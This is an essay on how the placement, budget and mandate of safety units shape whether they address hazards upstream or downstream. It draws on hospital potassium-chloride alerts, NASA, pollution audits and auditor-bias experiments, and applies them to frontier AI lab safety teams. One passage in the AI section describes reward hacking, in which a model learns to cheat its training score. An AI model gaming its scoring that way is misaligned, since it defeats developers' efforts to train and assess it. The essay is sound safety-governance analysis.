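# How the mandate and placement of AI lab safety teams shape which risks they address

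## What a safety unit is and where it can intervene

A safety unit is a team or office whose main job is to reduce harm from what the rest of its organisation makes or does. Hospitals have patient safety departments, airlines have safety offices, and the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier labs) have teams that test those models for dangerous abilities or watch for misuse. Whoever sets up such a unit has to decide whom it answers to, which could be the chief executive, a board committee or the manager whose work it checks. They also have to decide what it is for, such as helping to design the product or dealing with what goes wrong once the product is in use. Hospitals and airlines have faced these choices for decades, longer than AI labs have, and most of the evidence about their effects comes from those two industries.

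### Placement and mandate

A unit's reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to, who set its goals and decide on promotions. Budget control is the power to decide how much money, staff and, in an AI lab, computing time the unit gets. The managers a unit answers to usually control its budget too, but a board committee could fund a unit that answers day to day to an engineering manager. Placement is the unit's position in the organisation, including its reporting line, its source of funds and its distance from the people who design the product. The staff of an embedded unit work inside the design or research teams and share their managers. An independent unit has managers and a budget separate from those of the teams whose work it checks.

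A safety unit's mandate is the written statement of which risks the unit covers, at which stages, and with what powers. Those powers may include stop authority, which is the power to halt a launch, a flight or a training run without needing the agreement of the people running it. The unit's title can be a poor guide to its mandate.

These features don't all move together, so units can't simply be called strong or weak. A unit can have a very senior reporting line and a very narrow mandate. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High Risk Medication Alert* (2021), which reissues an alert from 2003, advises hospital chief executives to form a team from several professions that keeps them or a hospital committee informed of its progress. The team's whole mandate is to reduce errors with one drug, potassium chloride. *Potassium Chloride Safety Recommendations Summary*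 (2005), from the medication-safety organisation ISMP Canada, gives much the same advice, except that the team updates a committee of the hospital's board.

The reverse is also possible. A patient safety officer's job description could cover every hazard in the building, while the officer answers to a deputy manager and has no budget. Stop authority can also be separate from rank. Under the Australian alert, nurses should refuse any order for intravenous potassium chloride that lacks instructions for dilution and infusion rate. This lets a nurse veto a doctor's prescription, but only for this drug and only when those instructions are missing.

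### The hierarchy of controls on a hospital ward

To describe where a unit can intervene, safety specialists often use the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of safety measures by how well they generally work. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for occupational safety, has five levels:

1. Elimination removes the hazard altogether.
2. Substitution swaps it for something safer.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep it away from people.
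4. Administrative controls, such as training and job rotation, change how people work around it.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, is the last resort.

The first three rank higher because they require little action from the people they protect. The ranking is a rule of thumb and has critics in healthcare, but it is useful for identifying where a safety unit can intervene.

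Concentrated potassium chloride is an example. Hospitals give potassium through a drip to patients whose blood level has fallen too low. Staff must dilute the concentrate first, because a rapid dose can stop the heart. Wards used to keep it in small ampoules that looked much like the ampoules of salt water nurses use to flush a drip line. In one case in the Australian alert, a patient said the drip in her hand was becoming painful. Someone flushed the line with potassium chloride from the medicine cupboard, mistaking it for salt water, and she stopped breathing within a few minutes.

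The most thorough response is to take the concentrate off the ward and stock ready-diluted bags instead. The Harvard physician Lucian Leape, whom the alert quotes, calls this a "forcing function", a procedure that makes a certain kind of error impossible. In 2002 the National Patient Safety Agency for England and Wales told hospitals to restrict the concentrate to intensive care environments and lock it up there. *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues, 2005) reports on inspections of 207 clinical areas in 20 hospital trusts over the three months after the deadline. Of the 125 areas without permission to stock the concentrate, five had it, and only one of those was a general medical ward. The measure did not depend on doctors having read the alert, since only 11 of the 37 junior doctors interviewed knew about it.

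This evidence is limited because the trusts had about six weeks' warning of the visit, 19 of the 20 had already done something about the concentrate before the alert, and the researchers counted ampoules, not injuries. The World Health Organization's *Control of Concentrated Electrolyte Solutions* (2007) does credit removal with a marked fall in deaths and disabling injuries, but it grades the evidence behind its advice as expert consensus.

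A hospital can instead leave the concentrate on the ward and mark it as dangerous. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* (Ofek, Magnezi and colleagues, 2016) describes a large Israeli hospital that did so for years. Every ward kept the ampoules in a separate cupboard under a special sticker, and nurses did the diluting. The hospital later switched most wards to ready-diluted bags. It had recorded several adverse events before the switch and none in the two years of follow-up, which is encouraging, though this is one hospital with no comparison. A sticker works only if people read it, and the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices ranks warnings in the middle of its own version of the hierarchy for medicines because they rely on human vigilance as well as on the system (ECRI, *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy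 of Effectiveness*).

Or the hospital can leave the ampoules where they are, train its staff and count on rescuing the patient if someone makes a mistake. Education is near the bottom of the medication-safety hierarchy because people forget their training or fail to apply it when it matters. Rescue is even weaker for this drug because, according to WHO, doctors usually cannot reverse the effects of wrongly given concentrate, and the patient usually dies.

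An upstream intervention changes design, training or procurement to remove a hazard, or make it less likely, before use. ("Training" here means training an AI model. Teaching staff to be careful is a downstream measure.) Buying ready-diluted bags is upstream. A downstream intervention is detection, warning, restriction or response once a system exists or harm has begun, so the sticker, the second nurse who checks the dose and the resuscitation team are all downstream. These categories only roughly match the hierarchy. A locked cupboard is a physical barrier, which puts it fairly high in the hierarchy, but it is downstream because the concentrate is already in the building.

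Which of these measures people can take depends a good deal on their position. The Australian alert advises directors of medical services, pharmacy and nursing to buy premixed bags and withdraw the ampoules, and it advises nurses to consider fluorescent warning labels and double-checks. Nobody in the hospital can redesign the ampoule. Eighteen of the managers and ward staff whom Lankshear and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer packaging and labels, which they needed the manufacturers to provide. Timing matters too. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being developed, but can be the hardest to fit into an existing one.

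### Why the lower rungs remain necessary

Downstream measures are still needed, because nobody can design out every hazard. Intensive care units, for example, need concentrated potassium because potassium levels can fall quickly during heart surgery and some patients cannot take the extra fluid in a dilute bag. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* (Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen, 2026) covers 440 potassium incidents that staff in Finnish intensive care units reported between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 149 involved the wrong concentration and 105 the wrong medicine. One patient died after someone misheard or misunderstood a drug's name. The study's small expert panel recommended some upstream measures, including ready-made potassium solutions, which Finnish hospitals could not buy. But most of its recommendations were downstream: barcode checks at the bedside, infusion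 pumps that enforce dose limits, alerts for abnormal blood results, separate storage, clearer labels and training.

Upstream changes can also create new hazards. Before the Israeli hospital switched to ready-diluted bags, its staff listed 13 ways the bags could cause problems. One was that the glucose in some bags could raise a diabetic patient's blood sugar. In Britain, a pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues about a consultant who had injected one of the stronger premixed solutions straight into a vein. Someone has to watch for such problems after the change, which is downstream work.

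Removal is seldom complete. AHRQ PSNet's *Administration of concentrated potassium chloride for injection during a code* (2021) summarises a warning that errors with the concentrate during resuscitation were still killing patients nearly two decades after the British and Australian alerts. The usual advice is therefore to combine measures from several levels. ECRI recommends putting safeguards at as many steps as possible between buying a drug and disposing of it, so that a later safeguard can catch an earlier mistake.

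### The same ladder for an AI model

A developer can similarly intervene at successive stages of an AI model's life. Suppose the developer worries that its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

A safety unit can first intervene when the developer chooses training data and objectives. A model learns from a very large body of text and then from a signal that rewards some kinds of answers over others. The developer can leave the most dangerous virology out of the text and reward the model for declining to help with weapons.

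The next stage is the training environment, a simulated setting where models now do much of their later learning by practising tasks, such as fixing software, and receiving an automatic score. If a model can raise its score by cheating, it may learn to cheat, which is called reward hacking. Repairing the scoring removes the cause. This stage and the previous one are upstream.

Testing before release is a borderline case. Specialists measure what the model can do, and red teams (people who act as attackers) try to make it misbehave. Testing counts as downstream because the model already exists and a test detects a hazard without removing it. But a bad result can lead the developer to retrain the model, which is an upstream change. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the findings reach people who can still change the design.

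Once the model is in use, the developer can screen requests and answers with filters and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. After an incident, the developer can close an account, patch a filter, withdraw the model or warn the authorities.

Labs generally do several of these at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers as adopting "defence-in-depth", combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one fails. This is similar to the advice on medicines. The analogy with the ward is weaker at the top of the ladder, where the aim is to remove the hazard altogether. A pharmacist can take an ampoule off the ward, but a model's knowledge of virology is spread through the whole model, and the part that would help an attacker overlaps with the part that would help a vaccine researcher. In this respect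 the developer is like the intensive care unit, which needs the dangerous drug for its ordinary work.

Labs usually divide the work among some version of the following functions.

| Function | Main task | Where it mostly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend | Data, objectives and training environment |
| Dangerous-capability testing (part of what OpenAI calls preparedness) | Measuring whether a model could, say, help with a biological or cyber attack | Testing before release |
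| Safeguards | Building filters and monitors against misuse | Use |
| Security | Preventing theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | From training onwards |
| Policy enforcement | Acting against users who break the rules | Use and incident response |

The labels are only a starting point, because a team's title may suggest a smaller or larger job than its mandate contains. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes an Anthropic Safeguards team that does more than the filtering and monitoring its name suggests. The team also writes usage policy, influences model training and tests models for harmful outputs, so its work runs through nearly every stage. A team that works mainly downstream can also contribute to an upstream fix if researchers act on the information it sends them. An Anthropic job notice for engineers on the Safeguards team includes reporting patterns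 of abuse to researchers, who can then harden the models in training.

Some of the AI literature uses "upstream" and "downstream" differently. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" for work on the safety of a general-purpose model, however it is later used, and "downstream" for work on the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Their distinction depends on how much is known about the setting, whereas the one in the hospital example depends on when someone intervenes. The same measure can therefore be upstream in one sense and downstream in the other. A filter that blocks dangerous questions to a general-purpose chatbot is downstream by timing, but McDermid and colleagues count it as upstream. A limit, set during design, on how hard a care-home robot can press against a frail resident is upstream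 by timing, but they would call it downstream.

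## Theory: why placement could change what a safety unit works on

People's positions limit what they can do about a hazard. A nurse, for example, can refuse a dangerous order but can't redesign the ampoule. Position may also affect which problems a safety unit works on when it has several options. This is less obvious, but economists, engineers and management researchers have given reasons to expect it. The reasons concern when the unit first sees a design, which parts of its work managers can count, who pays it, how much it knows about the product, and which problems people bring to it. All of these are hypotheses with testable predictions.

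### Timing

By the later stages of a project, other teams have built parts that depend on the design, testers have approved those parts, and the company has promised customers a date. Removing a hazard then means redoing finished work. A unit that first sees the product at this stage may find the hazard quickly, and everyone may agree that a redesign would be best. But even when everyone is careful and honest, the unit will tend to recommend a warning, a restriction or extra monitoring, because those still fit the project's schedule and budget.

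Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, describe a computer model of spacecraft development at NASA, which they built partly from interviews with 44 NASA employees. In the model, managers who insisted on early safety analyses got a safer spacecraft at lower cost, because engineers had less work to redo. Managers who pushed hard on the schedule changed the completion date by less than 2% and made the spacecraft much less safe. Changes to the requirements did more damage the later they came. The researchers built the cost of rework into the model, so these results aren't independent evidence that late changes are expensive, but they show that early safety work could pay for itself under fairly ordinary assumptions.

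The effect probably varies by product. Replacing an aircraft's wing after certification is very expensive, whereas a software company can sometimes patch its product overnight. AI models may be in between, since giving a finished model some further training costs much less than training a new one.

If timing matters, units that see designs earlier should get more upstream changes made than units with the same powers and reporting line that see designs later. The idea would lose support if early and late reviewers recommended much the same mix of redesigns and warnings, and got the same share accepted.

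### Measurement

A response team has a record of each account it closes or patient it resuscitates, but nobody can identify the people spared harm when someone removes a hazard during design.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what an employer should do when only part of a job is easy to measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. This pay scheme may make the teacher work harder, but it may also lead the teacher to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

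In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ on another. The personal cost of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task. The employer can't see how the worker divides the hours, only an imperfect measure of performance, x. The wage is w = αx + β, where α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. If x reflects only the second task, only hours on that task earn a bonus, so any positive bonus rate moves all of the worker's effort to it. If the first task is essential, the employer does better to set α to zero and pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that amount, will divide their time as the employer asks.

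Visible results can affect a safety unit's budget, its headcount and its members' promotions. Safety staff rarely earn commissions, but these incentives could have much the same effect as a bonus.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. An AI lab's safety team has 100 hours a week. An hour of upstream work, repairing the scoring in training environments, prevents 10 units of harm, and an hour of downstream work, reviewing suspicious accounts, prevents 4. Managers credit the team with only a tenth of the harm it prevents upstream, because they can't see the rest, but with three quarters of the harm it prevents downstream. The team therefore gets 1 unit of credit for an upstream hour and 3 for a downstream hour.

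| How the unit spends its 100 hours | Harm averted | Credit received |
|---|---|---|
| All on training environments (upstream) | 1,000 | 100 |
| All on account review (downstream) | 400 | 300 |

A unit that wants credit moves entirely to account review. Its recorded achievements triple, while the harm it averts falls by 60%.

In practice, the first hours on a task usually achieve the most, so the shift would be less extreme. Suppose that u hours upstream avert 100√u units of harm and d hours downstream avert 40√d, and that managers credit the same shares as before. The safety unit would avert the most harm by spending about 86 hours upstream and 14 downstream. It would earn the most credit by spending 10 hours upstream and 90 downstream, which would avert about 35% less harm.

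This argument assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that make each other easier, where a bonus for the measurable task leads to more of the other too. Incident response might make prevention easier if investigating an attack shows staff where the design is weak and saves them a long search. The bonus has this effect only if one task lowers the effort the other takes, and it isn't enough for the two to be worth more to the employer in combination.

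Another remedy is to split the job. In a further version of the model, the employer gives one worker the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives, and another worker the measurable tasks, with strong incentives. A safety unit could similarly have a separate prevention team whose budget doesn't depend on any counts. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up tasks. A prevention team would also still need to hear about incidents from the people handling them.

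If the theory is right, units whose budgets and promotions depend on countable output will spend less of their time on upstream work than similar units with fixed funding. A change in what managers count would be a good test. If a hospital began rewarding its safety office for closing incident reports quickly, and the office kept spending as much time on equipment and purchasing, the theory would be wrong about at least that office.

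### How firefighting starves prevention

Response can crowd out prevention even when nobody is chasing credit. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies that were trying to improve how they worked. They describe a sequence that begins when a factory or a design team falls short of its target:

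1. Managers can push people to work harder, which raises output at once, or have them improve the process, which takes months or years to pay off and lowers output in the meantime.
2. Most managers push. Once staff have no spare hours left, they make time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation.
3. Output goes up, because neglected equipment takes a while to deteriorate. The managers conclude that pushing works.
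4. Breakdowns then increase and output falls short again, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Promotions can make the trap harder to escape, because companies promote the people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. At plants that then adopted a programme of planned maintenance, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Better-run plants may have been quicker to adopt such programmes, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. At a BP refinery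 in Ohio, members of one team had known for eight years how to stop burning off surplus butane. When they finally made the change, it took two weeks and $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year. The delay is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge or money. Most of the figures from these cases are about pumps and costs, not injuries.

This account and the multitask model imply different remedies. A fixed budget would remove the reward for visible work, but it wouldn't stop a unit from putting off prevention during a month with many incidents. Someone would also have to protect the time for prevention, perhaps by assigning prevention to people who don't answer emergency calls. If Repenning and Sterman are right, a run of incidents should cut the time a unit spends on prevention, and that time should stay low after the incidents die down. If it usually recovered without anyone protecting it,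 the trap they describe would not exist.

### Dependence

A safety finding usually goes against someone's interests. If that person also sets the safety unit's budget and decides on promotions, the unit's staff have a reason to soften the finding, delay it, or not look very hard in the first place. Nobody has to order them to do this, because they may learn over a few years which reports are unwelcome.

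A unit's dependence on a project's manager could also affect which remedies it proposes. A redesign or a delay is likely to burden the manager more than a new warning label, so the unit has more reason to suggest the label. It might report every hazard it finds and still work mostly on measures added after the design is set.

Many of the NASA employees interviewed for Dulac and colleagues' 2007 report thought that something like this had happened there. They agreed with the official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia that programme managers could in effect "buy" as much or as little safety advocacy as they wanted. Repenning and Sterman found that engineers in every organisation they studied routinely hid serious design problems for fear of how managers would react. At one company the engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each of them concealed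 defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first. Companies therefore found out about problems late, when repairs cost more. These are people's accounts of their own workplaces, and we can't tell from them how much would have changed if someone else had been paying.

The effect may be small. A manager who will have to answer for an accident has some interest in hearing bad news early, and many safety specialists would be ashamed to understate a risk. The theory predicts that, given the same evidence, checkers whose pay or promotion depends on the team they are checking should report less risk than checkers who depend on someone else. Trials that changed how auditors were paid come close to testing this directly. If the two groups' reports were equally severe, it would be much harder to justify moving safety units out of the engineering organisation.

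### Access

Moving safety staff out of design teams could also have drawbacks. Staff in an independent unit don't usually join the designers' daily conversations. They learn about the product from documents and formal reviews, which tend to record what the designers decided but leave out the options they rejected or the parts that worry them. After a few years away from design work, the staff may also lose the skill to propose a workable alternative. Designers then have less reason to consult them, so the staff see new designs even later, when fundamental changes are harder to make.

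*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) models the space shuttle programme. In the model, risk hardly changes at first as NASA hands more of the work to contractors. Past a certain point, the agency can no longer oversee the contractors or fit their work together safely, and risk rises steeply. The scenario is about outsourcing, but it may be relevant to safety units because it suggests that a checker could lose touch with the work for some time before anyone noticed the harm.

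If this hypothesis is right, independent units will join projects later than embedded units and propose fewer design changes, even if they find as many hazards. It is wrong if independent units change designs as early and as often as embedded units do.

### Jurisdiction

A unit may also miss a risk because nobody brings it to the unit's attention. Suppose a company calls its safety team "incident response" and gives it a mandate to match. An engineer with a vague worry about next year's design probably won't think to take it there. The team will hear mostly about incidents, hire people who are good at handling them, and become less useful to the worried engineer. This would happen even if the team had a generous budget, an independent reporting line and very able staff.

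Problems that fall between two mandates may be especially likely to be neglected. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven, according to the 2007 report by Dulac and colleagues. The ministry responsible for the water supply and the ministry responsible for public health each thought the other was following up earlier reports of poor water quality. The government had also closed a testing laboratory, and the private companies that took over didn't have to tell the ministries when they found bacteria. Dulac and colleagues cite earlier research that accidents are most likely where two controllers' duties meet or overlap. If so, giving every unit a broader mandate wouldn't necessarily help, because each could assume another was dealing with the problem.

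The best test of this account would be an organisation rewriting a unit's mandate while keeping the same staff, budget and managers. If the account is right, the mix of problems people bring to the unit should then change, probably within months. If the mix stayed the same, or continued to follow the hazards actually present, the wording of mandates would matter less than the account implies. Such tests are likely to be rare, because organisations that rewrite a mandate often change the manager and budget too.

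### The conflict between independence and access

Separating a safety unit from the designers makes it easier for the unit to report bad news, but harder for it to learn of problems while the design can still change. Embedding the unit with the designers has the opposite effects. An organisation could partly avoid this trade-off by seating safety staff among the designers while someone outside the design team decides their pay and promotion. But people who share an office with a team, and may later want a job on it, could still find it hard to stop that team's launch.

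After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an independent technical authority and tried to keep it both separate from projects and informed about them. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders had to approve safety-related technical decisions, and their managers and budgets were separate from those of the projects. They relied for information on "trusted agents", who also worked on the projects. Dulac and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that the plan shielded the warrant holders, but not the trusted agents, from budget and schedule pressure. Most of the safety analyses also came from staff outside the authority.

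The office of NASA's chief engineer asked the MIT group to assess the plan. The group did so partly by simulation, using system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as a set of quantities that affect one another over time. Some links form balancing loops, which counteract a change, and others form reinforcing loops, which amplify it. Three processes in the model are especially relevant to placement.

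The first is complacency. When the authority succeeds, accidents become rare and people start to think safety is a solved problem. Managers move money to more urgent work, the safety analyses get worse, and the authority's decisions get worse with them.

Another process begins when the number of incidents to investigate rises. At first the trusted agents keep up by working faster, which forms a balancing loop. As the load grows, the loop becomes a reinforcing one because they cut corners, their investigations lead to weaker fixes, and the weaker fixes allow more incidents.

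Prestige also reinforces itself. An influential authority attracts the best engineers, whose good decisions add to its influence. Once its standing starts to fall, good engineers stay away and it falls further.

The group ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the authority's settings by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority quickly became effective, declined slowly as complacency set in, and then levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. In the other runs, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. Too little money, staff or support pushed the authority past a tipping point, after which accidents became frequent. The accidents brought more money for safety analysis, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make much use of it. Overwhelmed safety staff began to waive requirements so the shuttle could keep flying.

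The 75% depends on the starting values and the 30% range, both of which the modellers chose, so it doesn't estimate the chance that NASA's real authority would keep its influence. They also added a late accident to the runs by hand, so the accident isn't a forecast. In their 2007 report, Dulac and colleagues advise readers to focus on comparisons between policies and the existence of tipping points rather than the exact numbers. Read that way, the simulation shows that the same organisation chart can lead to lasting influence or to collapse, depending on fairly modest differences in resources and support. It also suggests that a growing backlog of investigations, or trouble recruiting the best engineers, could give an earlier warning than waivers, which pile up only after risk has started to climb.

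The simulations can't show whether independence makes people more candid. In a first, simpler test, Dulac and colleagues represented the authority by raising the quality of reporting, the quality of safety reviews and the power of safety staff. Risk then fell, as one would expect, because they had built the benefits of independence into the model.

Who does the safety work may also matter, alongside the choice between independence and access. In the later model of spacecraft development, Dulac and colleagues simulated NASA assigning its most respected technical leaders to safety work. The spacecraft became much safer, with little effect on cost or schedule. These leaders could produce good analyses in time for designers to use them, and had the standing to make designers listen. This result also follows partly from what the modellers assumed, although many of the NASA employees they interviewed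 had told them that respected people were valuable in this way.

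## Experiments on whom a checker answers to

With help from the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran an experiment with real auditors and factories. It came close to testing whether independence makes checkers more honest.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the regulator a report with the readings and some recommendations. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

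Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
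3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

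The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two arrangements.

Under the old arrangement, auditors underreported pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates from their boilers, but 59% exceeded it in the rechecks. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range when rechecked. Across all pollutants, auditors' readings met the standard 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks did. The new arrangement cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

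The auditors' characters don't explain the difference, because in the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying it. This is good evidence for the dependence argument, at least where the organisation being checked pays the checker directly.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the comparison plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants inflated the overall difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

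The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

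Because the trial tested the four parts as a package, it can't show how much of the honesty came from independence and how much from the rechecks, the higher fee or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues think the parts needed one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the work, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned could still win business through a reputation for leniency. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered separately, since reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began, but no randomly chosen group of treated plants went without it. So a company that gives its safety unit a separate budget but has nobody re-test a sample of the unit's findings has copied only part of what worked in Gujarat.

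### When the checker believes the biased answer

The Gujarat auditors reported measurements that someone else could repeat. Safety specialists often have to make judgements instead, such as whether a test result is reassuring enough to launch a product. In such cases, a checker might lean towards an employer's view without noticing.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five invented cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically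 significant.

The effect is modest, but the manipulation was only a line of text, and the auditors had no client to please and no fee at risk. They also had reason to be on guard against bias, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

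In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public to play the buyer and seller of a company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned extra money if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

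Advisers were clearly biased even when they were paid a fixed fee. Tying their pay to the client's profit or to future business made no significant difference. In the last experiment, getting to know the client personally made no significant difference either. These comparisons had only about nine advisers in each combination of role and condition, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

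*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports a similar result with higher stakes for the people being judged. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

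In the dependence argument, safety staff know what they have found and then soften it. If they instead sincerely come to see the evidence as their side does, protecting their pay and promotions would help less than the argument implies. Whose side they think they are on would also matter, and that could depend as much on daily contact with the product team as on the organisation chart.

### Reporting lines inside a company

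Internal auditors resemble a safety unit more closely than outside accountants do, because they work for the organisation whose controls they check. Researchers have proposed internal audit for AI labs. The usual advice is that internal auditors should answer mainly to the board's audit committee, not to management. Experimental support for this advice is mixed.

Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, found that internal auditors were somewhat less likely to classify a flaw in a particular process as serious when management had the main influence over them, roughly as the advice would predict. But auditors overseen mainly by the audit committee might under-report weaknesses in the committee itself.

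An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), 172 experienced internal auditors gave lower ratings of fraud risk when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. They felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. A plausible reason is that bad news may cause more trouble for everyone, including the person who delivers it, when it reaches the board.

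Career prospects might explain some of the disagreement. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers, who spend a few years there before moving into the business. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, asked 79 internal auditors to assess an investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. Where internal audit was a training ground, auditors who reported to management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted. Where it wasn't, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. However, the auditors' overall recommendations were unexpectedly more favourable when they reported to the committee. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, found no significant difference between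 the judgements of trainees and career auditors, and the reporting line didn't significantly change that comparison.

I would not read much into any one of these results, which come from auditors' answers to written cases.

Nobody's job depended on the answers in these experiments, but together the results give little reason to expect that having a unit report to the board will reliably make its staff more candid.

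The checkers' earlier work made a clearer difference. De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, asked 117 certified internal auditors about a chief internal auditor at an invented construction company. One of his staff had found a serious breakdown in the company's risk procedures. The chief auditor could report it to the audit committee, as company policy required, or quietly fix it. In one version he had only reviewed the procedures, while in the other he had also helped to set them up and had made decisions about how to respond to risks.

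On a nine-point scale, participants rated how likely he was to report the breakdown at 7.2 if he had only reviewed the procedures and 5.2 if he had helped to create them. A close relationship with a strong audit committee made no significant difference. Asking participants to predict someone else's behaviour may get franker answers on a sensitive subject, but it doesn't show what they would do themselves.

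This result points to another drawback of embedding safety staff in design teams. Staff who help shape a design are partly responsible if it later fails, so reporting the failure means admitting a mistake. A company could reduce the problem by having different people test the finished product, as long as the testers still talk to those who worked on the design.

### Senior managers on hospital wards

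A candid report achieves little unless someone with enough authority acts on it. Many American and British hospitals have tried to solve this by sending senior managers to the wards to hear about safety problems. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested such a programme over 18 months. They randomly assigned 24 of 92 randomly selected US hospitals to run the programme and used the other 68 for comparison.

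Chief executives and other senior managers each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching work in an area such as the emergency department or intensive care. They also held meetings where staff could raise concerns. Managers and staff then discussed the problems, decided what to do about them and assigned people to make the fixes. A cycle took about three months in each area. On average, an area identified 19 problems and acted on 11.

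Nurses rated whether quality and safety were improving on a five-point scale before and after the programme. Ratings in the programme's areas fell by 0.17 points relative to similar areas in the other hospitals. The drop is small, but Tucker and Singer had expected a rise. They suspect that managers raised hopes by asking for ideas and then disappointed people by doing too little about them.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because four of the 24 hospitals dropped out, as did 20 of the 68 comparison hospitals, and only 39% of the staff surveyed at the end replied. The hospitals also refused to share their records of safety incidents, so the trial measured nurses' opinions rather than harm to patients.

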